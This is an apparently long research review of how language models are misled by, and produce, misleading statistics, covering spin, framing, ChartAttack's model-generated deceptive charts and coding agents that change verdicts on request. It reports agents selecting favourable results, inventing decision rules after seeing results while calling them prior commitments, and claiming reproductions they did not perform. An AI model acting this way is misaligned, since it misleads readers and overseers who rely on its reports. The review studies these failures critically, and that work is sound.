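| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Much of the weight that models gave the analyst came from the description of a sound method. Adding valid statistics increased that weight further, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

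The three subjects support that conclusion to different degrees. On advertising, the models rarely identified the flaw even in a review, so their trust in the discussion may reflect only a lack of knowledge.

On retention, some models used what they knew. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all the sources' influence on the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 60% with the method alone, 72% with the valid interval and 60% with the impossible one. The shares were 44%, 66% and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4. These three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit, which is how Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader should treat it. When asked to name the most credible source, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one.

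Prevalence gives the clearest evidence that models can identify a flaw in review but fail to apply that knowledge in discussion. Five of the six models named the flaw, an impossible correlation, in at least 75% of reviews. In the discussion, however, the analyst's share of influence on Opus was higher when the correlation was impossible (84%) than when it was valid (75%). Doubts about the correlation appeared in only 1% to 6% of cases in those five models' written reasoning, which the researchers could read.

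Models did not always change their estimate after noticing a problem. On retention, they questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those cases. In one case, Opus noted the "suspiciously tight" interval but called the analyst's figure the most rigorous and adopted it unchanged. The rates of questioning are approximate because the model that classified the reasoning disagreed with a human annotator about this label in 19 of 100 cases.

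Relying on the analyst may be reasonable, because the analyst described a model built on 2,400 accounts while the other sources gave little or no method. A careful reader might decide that the analyst had misreported the interval but still had the best estimate. The weight placed on the analyst doesn't show whether it came from this reasoning or from a failure to check. The review task also differs from the other task in two ways, since it includes a request to find faults and leaves out the competing sources.

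The versions with an unsuitable method are closer to an accurate but misleading statistic, because a correctly calculated figure can still answer the wrong question. With statistics attached, the models identified this flaw in at least 76% of reviews, and in the discussion they gave such claims little more weight than a bare number. But these messages also left out details, such as the 18 months of customer data behind the retention figure, so the models may have been reacting to the vagueness rather than the method.

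### Asking for checks during the discussion

Pradhan and Goley added three instructions to the discussion task. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. A request to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced trust in the impossible statistics for most models, but usually reduced trust in the valid ones too. The third instruction listed the relevant checks, including whether an interval was plausible for its sample size.

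The checklist helped all six models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, although the researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism. Before the checklist, the weight each model gave the analyst differed by no more than 0.10 between valid and impossible statistics. With it, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.28. Opus's weight on the analyst fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the falls were 0.22 and 0.04. However, Qwen and OLMo trusted both kinds of claim more than before, and a user would rarely know which checks to list.

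Pradhan and Goley looked for a cause inside Qwen and OLMo using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When the input was a claim alone, a probe trained on one subject could usually separate valid from impossible statistics on another, though sometimes with the labels reversed. When the claim was part of a discussion, separation fell to near chance. A probe trained and tested only on retention discussions still worked almost perfectly in OLMo, so the model's activity did reflect the odd interval, but the probes found no general signal of invalidity that carried over to other subjects.

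### Spin in medical abstracts

In medical abstracts, *spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify, often after a trial has failed to find a statistically significant effect. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts that reported real results from cancer trials with non-significant main results. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a neutral version that Boutron and colleagues had written for an earlier experiment with clinicians and medical researchers, replacing the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

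In one breast cancer trial, the hazard ratio for the disease getting worse was 0.92, where 1 means no difference between treatments and lower values favour treatment A. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the result did not rule out that treatment A was somewhat worse. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as the comparison treatment, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective".

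The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points and the human experts' ratings by 0.71. Each of the 22 models shifted more than the experts did.

When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time and GPT-4o mini 85%. Even the models with over 80% accuracy shifted their ratings more than the experts did, so they could recognize spin in the same abstracts that influenced them.

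Asking models in a single prompt to look for spin and then give a rating reduced the average shift to 1.14 points. Telling them correctly whether the abstract contained spin reduced it only to 1.94, and giving them their own earlier verdicts reduced it to 2.59. Looking for spin as part of the task helped models more than being told correctly whether it was there. A correct warning had also done little to help models reading misleading charts.

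Some of the shift may be reasonable, because the paired abstracts can differ in their evidence as well as their wording. In a cervical screening trial, the results quoted from the version with spin cover only women with milder abnormalities, among whom adding treatment A raised detection from 11.4% to 14.4% (*p* = 0.035, one-sided). The neutral version gives the overall rates, 19.9% and 21.8%, which did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.143). GPT-4o mini rated the benefit 7 based on the version with spin and 3 based on the neutral one. However, the experts' ratings of the same pairs shifted much less.

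All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and the abstracts in the first test cover only cancer. Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from other specialties, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average shift was smaller, at 1.99 points, possibly because GPT-4o removed less of the spin. No human experts rated these abstracts.

### Summaries that pass the spin on

Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts at a fifth-grade reading level, which tests whether models produce misleading text without being asked to. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, about the same difference as for the abstracts themselves.

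The size of the difference depended more on which model did the rating than on which wrote the summary. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so the effect on people is unknown. Still, the summaries evidently kept enough of the spin to influence another model, though Yun and colleagues do not claim that rewriting made it stronger.

The framing of a user's question can also influence a model's answer about medical evidence. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared models' answers to patients' questions with different framings. These answers generally agreed on the direction of the evidence less often than answers to baseline questions did. This happened with both technical and plain language.

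### Relative risks, gains and losses

Researchers do not appear to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether models judge a treatment differently when its effect is given as a relative or an absolute risk. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011), people thought a treatment was most beneficial when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, and least beneficial when they saw absolute survival rates. They made the most accurate decisions when they saw several formats together.

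The closest recent experiments on models compare descriptions of gains with descriptions of losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. It describes the same probability in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models then recommended the action, recommended against it, or answered "uncertain".

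The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons, but switched it between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o mini, and was 33% for GPT-5. In a test with repeated runs, standardizing how the prompt stated the probability reduced that share from 34.2% to 6.7%.

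Choices between a safe and a risky option can shift even more. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that models given no further information chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described losses rather than gains. Among students who had read little or no extra information, the difference was 19 points, but they always answered the gain scenarios first, so the order may have contributed.

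These results don't show how models handle relative risk. An 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure contain the same information, so a consistent model should give the same advice for both. A relative risk given alone, however, leaves out the baseline risk. An experiment could give models the relative risk, the absolute risk or both, and record whether they ask for the baseline when it is missing.

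### Missing denominators and missing numbers

Tests of whether models notice a missing denominator also appear to be lacking. The nearest evidence is about what models leave out of their own answers. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 people asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat about breast or prostate cancer screening. Raters scored the answers against two health information standards, whose criteria include stating which group a risk applies to and giving benefits and harms in numbers.

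Participants who had no help writing prompts received answers that earned about 17% and 13% of the maximum scores. Even with detailed prompts that the researchers wrote, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half. The scores combine many criteria, so readers can't tell from them how often the denominator was missing. Participants were also told to ask about screening in general, but most points on the second standard were for information about a specific test.

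In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews (2026) tested whether a language model keeps the numbers when it rewrites a text. They gave ChatGPT scientific papers on six medical procedures and asked it to explain the risks to an average patient. ChatGPT left out every percentage. One paper reported weakness in 95% of chemotherapy patients and fatigue in 90%, but the summary said that patients "may feel very tired or weak". That is true, but it makes two nearly universal side effects sound uncertain.

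When the researchers uploaded both a patient leaflet and a scientific paper with the same prompt, ChatGPT used none of the paper's additional evidence. When the prompt named the paper and allowed ChatGPT to use its details, it included 94% of the evidence items. GPT-4 and GPT-5 gave consistent results. As in the reviews of statistical claims, the model used the information only when the prompt pointed to it. But the study is small, and its request for a short, easy explanation may have encouraged ChatGPT to leave out numbers.

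Replacing numbers with words can also mislead patients, because the words can have official meanings that patients don't know. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) gives the European Commission's definitions for drug labels, in which a "rare" side effect occurs in up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one in up to 1 in 10. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* found that models often declined to put numbers on such terms, and that the numbers they did give were closer to lay interpretations than to clinical guidelines. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models were generally consistent when they turned probabilities into words, but the words matched the probabilities poorly. A model explaining a leaflet that uses "rare" correctly can therefore still give the patient a wrong idea of the risk.

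## Models generating misleading charts on request

In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make misleading charts when told to. They gave a code-writing model the correct data for a chart, a question about the data and the right answer. The model could change how the chart was drawn but not the values, and it had to state which wrong answer its chart would lead readers to give. A separate program then drew the chart, and other models and people answered the question from it.

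The data did not change, so readers could still recover the right answer. If the data had changed, a reader's mistake might have come from a false number rather than from the chart's design. The right answer could still be hard to read, though. A numerical answer counted as right if it was within 5% of the true value, so for a bar of 50 a reader could be off by 2.5 units. If the new axis covers three times the range, those 2.5 units take up a third as much space on the page as before.

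### Eleven ways to alter a drawing

The researchers started from the 74 issues in Lo and colleagues' taxonomy. They kept an issue only if it occurred at least five times in real charts, earlier research had covered it, it broke a rule of chart design, and a program could apply it without changing the data or the right answer. Thirteen issues qualified, and the researchers merged three overlapping colour problems into one, leaving 11. All 11 are design misleaders, and all the charts are bar or line charts.

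Before testing any generator, they wrote a program that applies the 11 misleaders by fixed rules. They ran it on charts from PlotQA, an older set of questions about charts of data from the World Bank and similar sources. Three vision-language models then answered the questions using the original and altered charts. The last column shows the models' drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Misleader | Change to the drawing | Points lost |
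|---|---|---|
| 3D | Perspective makes nearer bars look larger | 32.1 |
| Inappropriate stacking | Separate bars become layers of one bar | 30.1 |
| Dual axis | Two series get different vertical scales | 13.1 |
| Misrepresentation | Bar sizes do not match the printed values | 11.8 |
| Inverted axis | Values run the unusual way | 10.8 |
| Inappropriate log scale | Equal distances stand for equal ratios, on data that do not call for it | 10.1 |
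| Inappropriate line chart | A line joins unrelated categories | 4.6 |
| Inappropriate axis range | The range is so wide that differences shrink | 3.7 |
| Ineffective colours | Categories get nearly the same colour | 2.9 |
| Truncated axis | The axis starts above zero | −0.3 |
| Inappropriate item order | Years or other ordered items appear out of sequence | −3.5 |

Average accuracy fell by 10.4 points, from 63.4% to 53.0%. The researchers then kept only the cases in which at least two of the three models had answered correctly on the original chart and wrongly on the altered one. Accuracy on these cases fell from 84.3% to 13.2%, mostly because they were selected for showing such a drop. The researchers then checked that the wrong answers agreed with each other and added charts from two other collections to create AttackViz, a dataset of 18,200 instances.

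The questions used to test the generators also come from AttackViz. For each question, at least one misleader had already fooled two or more of the three models, so the results below would probably be weaker on charts that weren't selected this way.

### Why the intended wrong answer is a stricter test

In their test, Chen and colleagues had already distinguished the wrong answer that a misleader suggests from other errors. The distinction matters more when a model makes the chart. Heavy 3D bars might lead one reader to answer that sales grew by 10%, another that they grew by 1%, and a third that they fell. The chart would have caused three errors, but it would be useless to someone who wanted readers to believe a particular claim.

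Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues therefore measured a *targeted deception rate* as well as the loss of accuracy:

targeted deception rate = answers that changed from right to the intended wrong one / answers that were right on the original chart.

To score well on this measure, the generator has to anticipate the specific mistake a reader will make. The measure is less strict when a question has only two possible answers, because any wrong answer is then the intended one.

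### Results on 19 reader models

The readers were 16 open vision-language models and three commercial ones: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 points on charts from PlotQA, which was also the source of the worked examples given to some of the generators. Every reader lost at least 4.4 points. On the other two collections, the average drop was 11.5 points for ChartQA and 12.3 for ChartX, or 11.9 across the two.

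Models that read ordinary charts well tended to lose more accuracy. The LLaVA-1.6 models answered 28–44% of questions correctly on the original PlotQA charts and lost 4 to 10 percentage points. The best InternVL-3.5 and Ovis-2.5 models started at 80–86% and lost 22 to 27 points. This is partly because a model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them.

The targeted deception rate on PlotQA was 11.2%, while only 1.7% of originally wrong answers changed to the intended one. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues conclude that the charts steer readers rather than merely confusing them, but their breakdown of the errors supports a weaker claim. Of the PlotQA answers that went from right to wrong, 29.5% matched the intended answer, so the charts steered some readers but more often caused other mistakes.

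The reported rates for the other collections are slightly higher, at 11.7% for ChartQA and 14.9% for ChartX, but they are inconsistent with the breakdown of new errors. On ChartQA, 11.3% of the new errors matched the intended answer, so the targeted rate could hardly exceed 11.3% even if every right answer had become wrong. Accuracy fell by only about 11 points, so the real rate is probably much lower.

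The 5% tolerance may explain the discrepancy. If the intended wrong answer is close to the right one, a reader who answers correctly both times can count as deceived. An audit of AttackViz found that 4.6% of the intended wrong answers for ChartQA were within 5% of the right answer, and another 20.9% differed from it by 5% to 10%. For PlotQA, the shares were 0.7% and 3.3%. The in-domain rate of 11.2% is therefore safer to rely on.

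### Confusing charts and misleading ones

The two measures also rank the misleaders differently. These are the PlotQA results for eight of the 11, averaged over the readers.

| Misleader | Points lost | Targeted deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate stacking | 41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D | 30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 | 15.6% |
| Misrepresentation | 18.8 | 9.6% |
| Inappropriate log scale | 18.8 | 6.9% |
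| Inappropriate line chart | 9.0 | 6.5% |
| Dual axis | 1.4 | 10.9% |
| Ineffective colours | −0.4 | 1.2% |

A 3D chart reduces accuracy more than an inverted axis does but shifts fewer answers to the intended one. The contrast is sharper on the other two collections, where 3D reduced accuracy by 55.1 and 61.4 points, with targeted rates of only 4.2% and 5.0%. Earlier attempts to extract data from 3D charts almost always failed, which suggests that 3D mainly stops models from reading the values.

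Stacking does both. If bars of 50 and 52 are stacked, the upper one ends at 102, and a reader who takes that height as the bar's value will answer 102. This mistake is easy to predict, which may be why stacking has the highest targeted rate.

Truncated axes did not lower the first three models' accuracy, although truncation is the misleader with the most evidence of an effect on human readers. The likely reason is that the questions asked for a value or the larger bar. An axis that starts at 48 leaves 50 and 52 as readable as before and spreads them further apart on the page, which may even make such questions easier. A test that scores only the values also misses the exaggerated impression that Correll and colleagues found in people.

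The generators' truncated axes lowered accuracy on PlotQA, but the drop was modest on ChartQA and ChartX. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. PlotQA often requires estimating a value from the height of a bar, such as a country's net savings, whereas many ChartQA questions ask for a label, such as which supermarket grew least.

### How much the generator contributed

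Some of the charts' misleading effect comes from the list of misleaders, however the generator chooses from it, so random selection is a useful comparison. For each chart, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues randomly drew as many applicable misleaders as the generator had chosen. InternVL-3.5-14B, one of the models reading the charts, lost 22.7 points on the random versions and 25.3 on the generator's.

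Random choice therefore accounted for about 90% of the effect, and the generator's choices added 2.6 points. Most of that gain came from truncated axes and axis ranges, which require deciding how far to move the limits. 3D, log scales and inverted axes are either on or off, so both methods often produced identical charts.

The generator also predicted a specific wrong answer, and InternVL-3.5-14B switched from the right answer to that one 13.2% of the time. The random method predicts no answer, so this rate has no baseline. A better control would have the generator predict readers' mistakes on the randomly altered charts too. The experiment shows that the generator has some ability to predict errors, but not whether choosing the misleader made those errors more predictable.

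Combining misleaders added little in a small trial with the same reader. Charts with both 3D and misrepresentation reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.6%, the same drop as 3D alone. The targeted rate was 14.8% for the combination, 11.1% for 3D and 13.0% for misrepresentation. These percentages are consistent with a set of 63 charts, so the differences in targeted rate would be only one or two answers.

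### People reading the same charts

The human study recruited 48 participants online and split them into two equal groups. In the first phase, everyone answered questions about 25 ordinary charts. In the second, one group saw 30 more ordinary charts and the other saw 30 that the generators had made misleading. Each person saw only one version of a chart, so nobody could spot the misleading changes by comparing the two.

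| Group | Right, first phase | Right, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts throughout | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| Misleading charts in second phase | 88.3% | 71.9% |

Misleading charts more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 11.7% to 28.1%. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.266 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.357). From the table, the odds of a right answer (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) are 88.3/11.7, or 7.5, for ordinary charts and 71.9/28.1, or 2.6, for misleading ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.34 instead.

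The published ratio differs because it comes from a regression that also adjusts for each person's first-phase accuracy, education, the type of chart and the misleader. The group that later saw misleading charts had done better in the first phase, with odds 1.31 times those of the other group. Dividing 0.34 by 1.31 gives 0.26, so this earlier difference accounts for most of the gap. Odds ratios also tend to move further from 1 when a regression adjusts for question difficulty.

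Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues describe the result as about 73% lower odds of a correct response. That is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean 73% fewer correct answers, when the actual reduction was about 19%.

The charts clearly made people less accurate, but the study did not score whether people gave the intended wrong answer. It also can't rank the misleaders, because most of them appeared on only two to five charts and the regression has no term for whether a given misleader affected the two groups differently. The figures for individual misleaders therefore partly reflect how hard the underlying questions were. Participants saw the charts without a surrounding article, source or argument, and knew that a language model had generated them.

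### Training a model to resist

Corrections such as answering from an extracted table do not change the model that reads the chart. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on AttackViz, and its accuracy on the PlotQA test set rose from 41.7% to 52.2%. That set evidently includes ordinary charts as well as misleading ones, since the model scored below 40% on each of the 11 misleaders before this training. Its accuracy on the misleading charts alone rose by about 21 points, weighted by the number of charts.

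On ordinary charts, accuracy fell in all three collections.

| Collection | Ordinary charts, before training | Ordinary charts, after training |
|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| ChartQA | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| ChartX | 94.5% | 70.6% |

At these rates, training improves overall accuracy on PlotQA charts only if more than about a third of them are misleading. If 5% are misleading, the model would be about 9 points less accurate after training than before.

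The gains also did not carry over to other charts. On ChartX, the trained model did worse on nine of the ten misleaders that applied and on the ordinary charts. On ChartQA, it gained up to 3 points on six misleaders but lost 15 on inverted axes. The model seems to have learned how PlotQA charts look when the program has altered them, which is of little use for reading charts in the news.

### Following orders and refusing them

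*ChartAttack* presents its method as a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. But the experiment did not show that the models would otherwise have refused. The researchers had two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, generate the charts and measured how well they followed the request. They used GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to read charts but did not ask them to make misleading ones.

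In one small test, the researchers gave the models a standing instruction to keep charts faithful to the data, then asked for misleading charts as usual. The success rate was 98.8%, 90.1% or 72.7%, depending on the model and type of chart, and in each case it was the same with and without the instruction. Success meant only that certain distortions were technically valid, not that they misled anyone. These models evidently did not treat the instruction as a reason to refuse, but a chatbot trained against deception might.

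The generators also worked from a list of misleaders with a definition of each, and a separate program plotted the charts. The experiment shows that a model can choose from such a list and supply suitable settings, but not that it would think of the misleaders itself.

Excluding reasoning misleaders matters more for ordinary use, where they are far more common than design misleaders, judging by the posts Lisnic and colleagues studied. A generator that could pick the starting year or write the caption could mislead in ways that checking the axes would not catch.

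### What models draw when nobody asks for distortion

Much less is known about the charts that models draw by default. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) had eight models draw charts to answer 25 questions about official Dutch statistics, and scored each attempt by hand on 22 yes-or-no criteria. They describe vertical axes that do not start at zero as a common flaw.

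That is evidence that the models truncate axes without being asked, but it does not show how often the charts would mislead. Many questions about official statistics concern change over time, which suits a line chart, and starting a line chart's axis at a non-zero value is often defensible. The models rarely followed good charting practice unless it was explained in the prompt, and they improved markedly when it was. Finding and processing the right data was a bigger problem. The search step ranked the correct table first for only 36% of the questions, so even a well-drawn chart could answer a question the user had not asked.

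An older study, *DracoGPT* (Wang, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), suggests why models may not apply what they know about good design when they draw charts. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models either to pick the better of two scatterplots or to complete a partly specified one. They then estimated how much weight each design choice carried in the models' answers. The preferences from the two tasks agreed only moderately, so a model could prefer one design when judging and another when drawing. Both sets of preferences also differed substantially from what experiments had found to help people read scatterplots quickly and accurately. The study did not cover truncated axes.

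Newer models still make flawed charts. According to *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote plotting code that ran without errors but produced charts with visual and structural defects. This research compares charts with an expected standard and does not test what readers conclude from them. An illegible label and a truncated axis both count as defects, but only the truncated axis is likely to make growth look larger.

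Anecdotes are weak evidence of how models produce misleading charts. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes a chart from the model's launch in which the bar for 69.1% was as tall as the bar for 30.8%. In another chart, about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT had made the charts, so the errors may be a person's mistake.

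No published study appears to measure how often current models truncate the axes of bar charts without being asked, or what they do when a user asks only for a persuasive chart and doesn't mention distortion. A model could meet that second request with a clear title and a well-chosen comparison, or it could start the axis at 48 instead of zero and leave out the years that don't support the user's point.

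Part of this would be easy to check from the code a model writes. Some plotting libraries, including Observable Plot, start bars at zero by default, as Observable's *Why never crop y axis part 2* explains. In such a library, a truncated bar chart requires an explicit setting, so researchers could count how often a model adds it when the request changes from "show our sales" to "show how well our sales are doing".

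## Coding agents that keep the estimates and change the verdict

A chart or summary usually comes after someone has chosen the data, the method and the comparison. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code over many steps, can now make all these choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user tells such an agent which result to look for.

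### One question and many possible analyses

The agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In a project that Breznau and colleagues reported in 2022, 73 teams of human researchers had already tested this on the same international survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Survey respondents said whether governments should be responsible for six things, including jobs, health care and housing. Each team had to choose countries, survey years, control variables, a statistical model, and whether to measure immigration by the share of foreign-born residents (the stock) or by new arrivals (the flow). One full set of these choices is a *specification*.

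Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each ran the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing any data, carried it out, and chose one of three verdicts: "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". The task's rules included "Do not tune results". Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex averaged 18.

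Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish two layers in this work. The *design* layer consists of the choices that produce the estimates. The *verdict* layer is the step from the estimates to a conclusion about the hypothesis, which requires a decision rule.

Suppose an agent has one estimate for each of the six policies. All six are negative, and two are statistically significant. If the rule requires four significant negative estimates, the data do not support the hypothesis. If it requires only one, or counts only the direction of the estimates, the data support it.

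Some rules are also much easier to satisfy by chance than others. If immigration had no effect and the six tests were independent, the probability of at least one significantly negative estimate would be 14% (1 − 0.975⁶). The probability of at least four would be below 1 in 100,000, but it would rise to 34% if the estimates only had to be negative, significant or not. The real tests are not independent, because the same people answered all six questions, but the probability still depends heavily on the rule.

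### Three prompts

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the task with three prompts. The default prompt was neutral about the hypothesis, but it mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made the agent less likely to conclude that the hypothesis was supported. The second added that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third, the confirmatory prompt, told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

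The belief alone had little effect. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The confirmatory prompt had a much larger effect on one of the agents.

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
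| Significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 10% of runs under one prompt and 90% under the other. With 20 runs per prompt, the exact 95% intervals for these rates are about 1–32% and 68–99%, which do not overlap. The share of estimates that favoured the hypothesis rose by about 7 percentage points, and the intervals for the two prompts overlapped.

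A verdict can change this much without new estimates because the default runs already included results that an agent could cite for a different verdict. An average run had 53 estimates, and about ten of them (19%) were significantly negative.

"Essentially the same" describes the estimates as a group. Claude Code did change its methods. For example, it used ordinary least squares, a standard regression method, in 22% of its models instead of 60%. A sample of 20 runs also can't rule out a modest shift in the estimates. Because the percentages pool main results with robustness checks, they don't show whether the one or two estimates that a report emphasised had moved.

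Codex's verdicts hardly changed, but its estimates may have. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The hypothesis predicts a negative effect, so this drop is in the requested direction, though again the intervals overlap. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices.

### What happened to the decision rule

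Under the default prompt, six of Claude Code's 20 plans committed in advance to a demanding counting rule, such as declaring support only if four or more of the six policies had a significantly negative estimate. Under the confirmatory prompt, only two did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code reached its new verdicts by leaving the rule out rather than relaxing it.

Their counts only partly support this. The next table splits Claude Code's runs by whether the plan had an explicit rule. It gives ranges because the paper reports that "at least 10" of the confirmatory runs without a rule ended in support.

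| Claude Code's plan | Support, default | Support, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|
| With an explicit rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Without an explicit rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Support became the usual verdict in both groups. Three more plans lacked a rule, but if the rates within each group had stayed at their default levels, that change would have raised the expected number of supportive verdicts only from 2 to less than 3. The missing rules therefore explain very little of the rise to 18.

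The conclusions changed more than the plans. Ten of the default conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two of the confirmatory ones did. Eight confirmatory plans had a rule, so at least six of those runs set a rule and then did not quote it in the conclusion. Some of these rules may also have been easy to satisfy.

Claude Code relaxed its criterion in three runs. In one, it added a rule after seeing the results, counting 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction as support. In another, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then preferred a loose count to the test required by its own main specification, which was not significant. In the third, it loosened the significance threshold to include a result with *p* = 0.10.

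Codex changed its rules differently, by more often adopting one that either the stock or the flow estimate could satisfy (5 runs instead of 1). If there is no real effect and the two tests are independent, such a rule raises the chance of a false verdict of support from 2.5% to 4.9%. Codex never relaxed the significance threshold to 0.10.

### Selection from accurate estimates

Claude Code's confirmatory reports are close to a pure case of misleading by selection. The agent actually ran the analyses behind its estimates, using methods that researchers can defend. The overall distribution of estimates barely changed, so invented numbers probably don't explain the 16 more verdicts of support. The agent could cite the quarter of its estimates that were significantly negative and give little weight to the rest, much as someone can describe a series as rising by choosing the start year.

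The verdict may be false as well as misleading, because "support" is a claim about the evidence as a whole. If the results fail a test set in the agent's own plan, a verdict of support is hard to defend as true. A description of the procedure can also be false. The agent that made up a counting rule after seeing its results called it "the decision rule I commit to here". A reader who takes this to mean that the rule came first will be wrong, and a report that said so outright would contain a false statement. Alizadeh and colleagues classified the verdicts and rules, but they do not report checking every factual statement in the conclusions.

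Agents also sometimes report numbers they have not calculated. The companion study *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten results that no one could reproduce because data or code were missing. Without the original papers, both agents correctly identified all ten as impossible to reproduce. When they also had the papers, Claude Code was right only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. A copied number may match the publication exactly, but the claim that the agent reproduced it is false.

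### Obedience and what a reader can see

Claude Code was following an instruction, so its behaviour is not evidence that it would select results without being asked. Alizadeh and colleagues also caution against reading the behaviour as intentional deception. But Claude Code could have followed the instruction without changing its verdict, by presenting the most favourable results, explaining that it had selected them, and still answering "lack of support" to the question about the hypothesis. The instruction also conflicted with the rule against tuning results, and Codex, which received both, seldom changed its verdict.

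Unlike the person who writes such a prompt, a colleague, journalist or official who receives only the report does not know what the agent did. They see a clear conclusion, standard methods and correct estimates. The missing decision rule is a weak clue, because half of Claude Code's default conclusions did not quote one either. If the two prompts were equally common, a conclusion without a quoted rule would have a 64% chance (18 of 28) of coming from the confirmatory prompt. For Codex, a plan without a rule would be even weaker evidence, since none of its default plans had one.

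Expert readers face the same difficulty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents with opposing beliefs analysed four scientific questions, including the one about immigration. Each agent tried 100 specifications and reported one, and in this study the reported estimates did move towards the assigned beliefs. Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as in a published paper, and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). Three people with doctoral-level statistical training rated each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

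The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another (an agreement score, Gwet's AC1, of 0.30 out of 1), so 78% is a rough figure. The reviewers also could not judge how the agent had selected an analysis, because the summary described one specification and left out the other 99, so passing the analysis did not mean approving of the selection.

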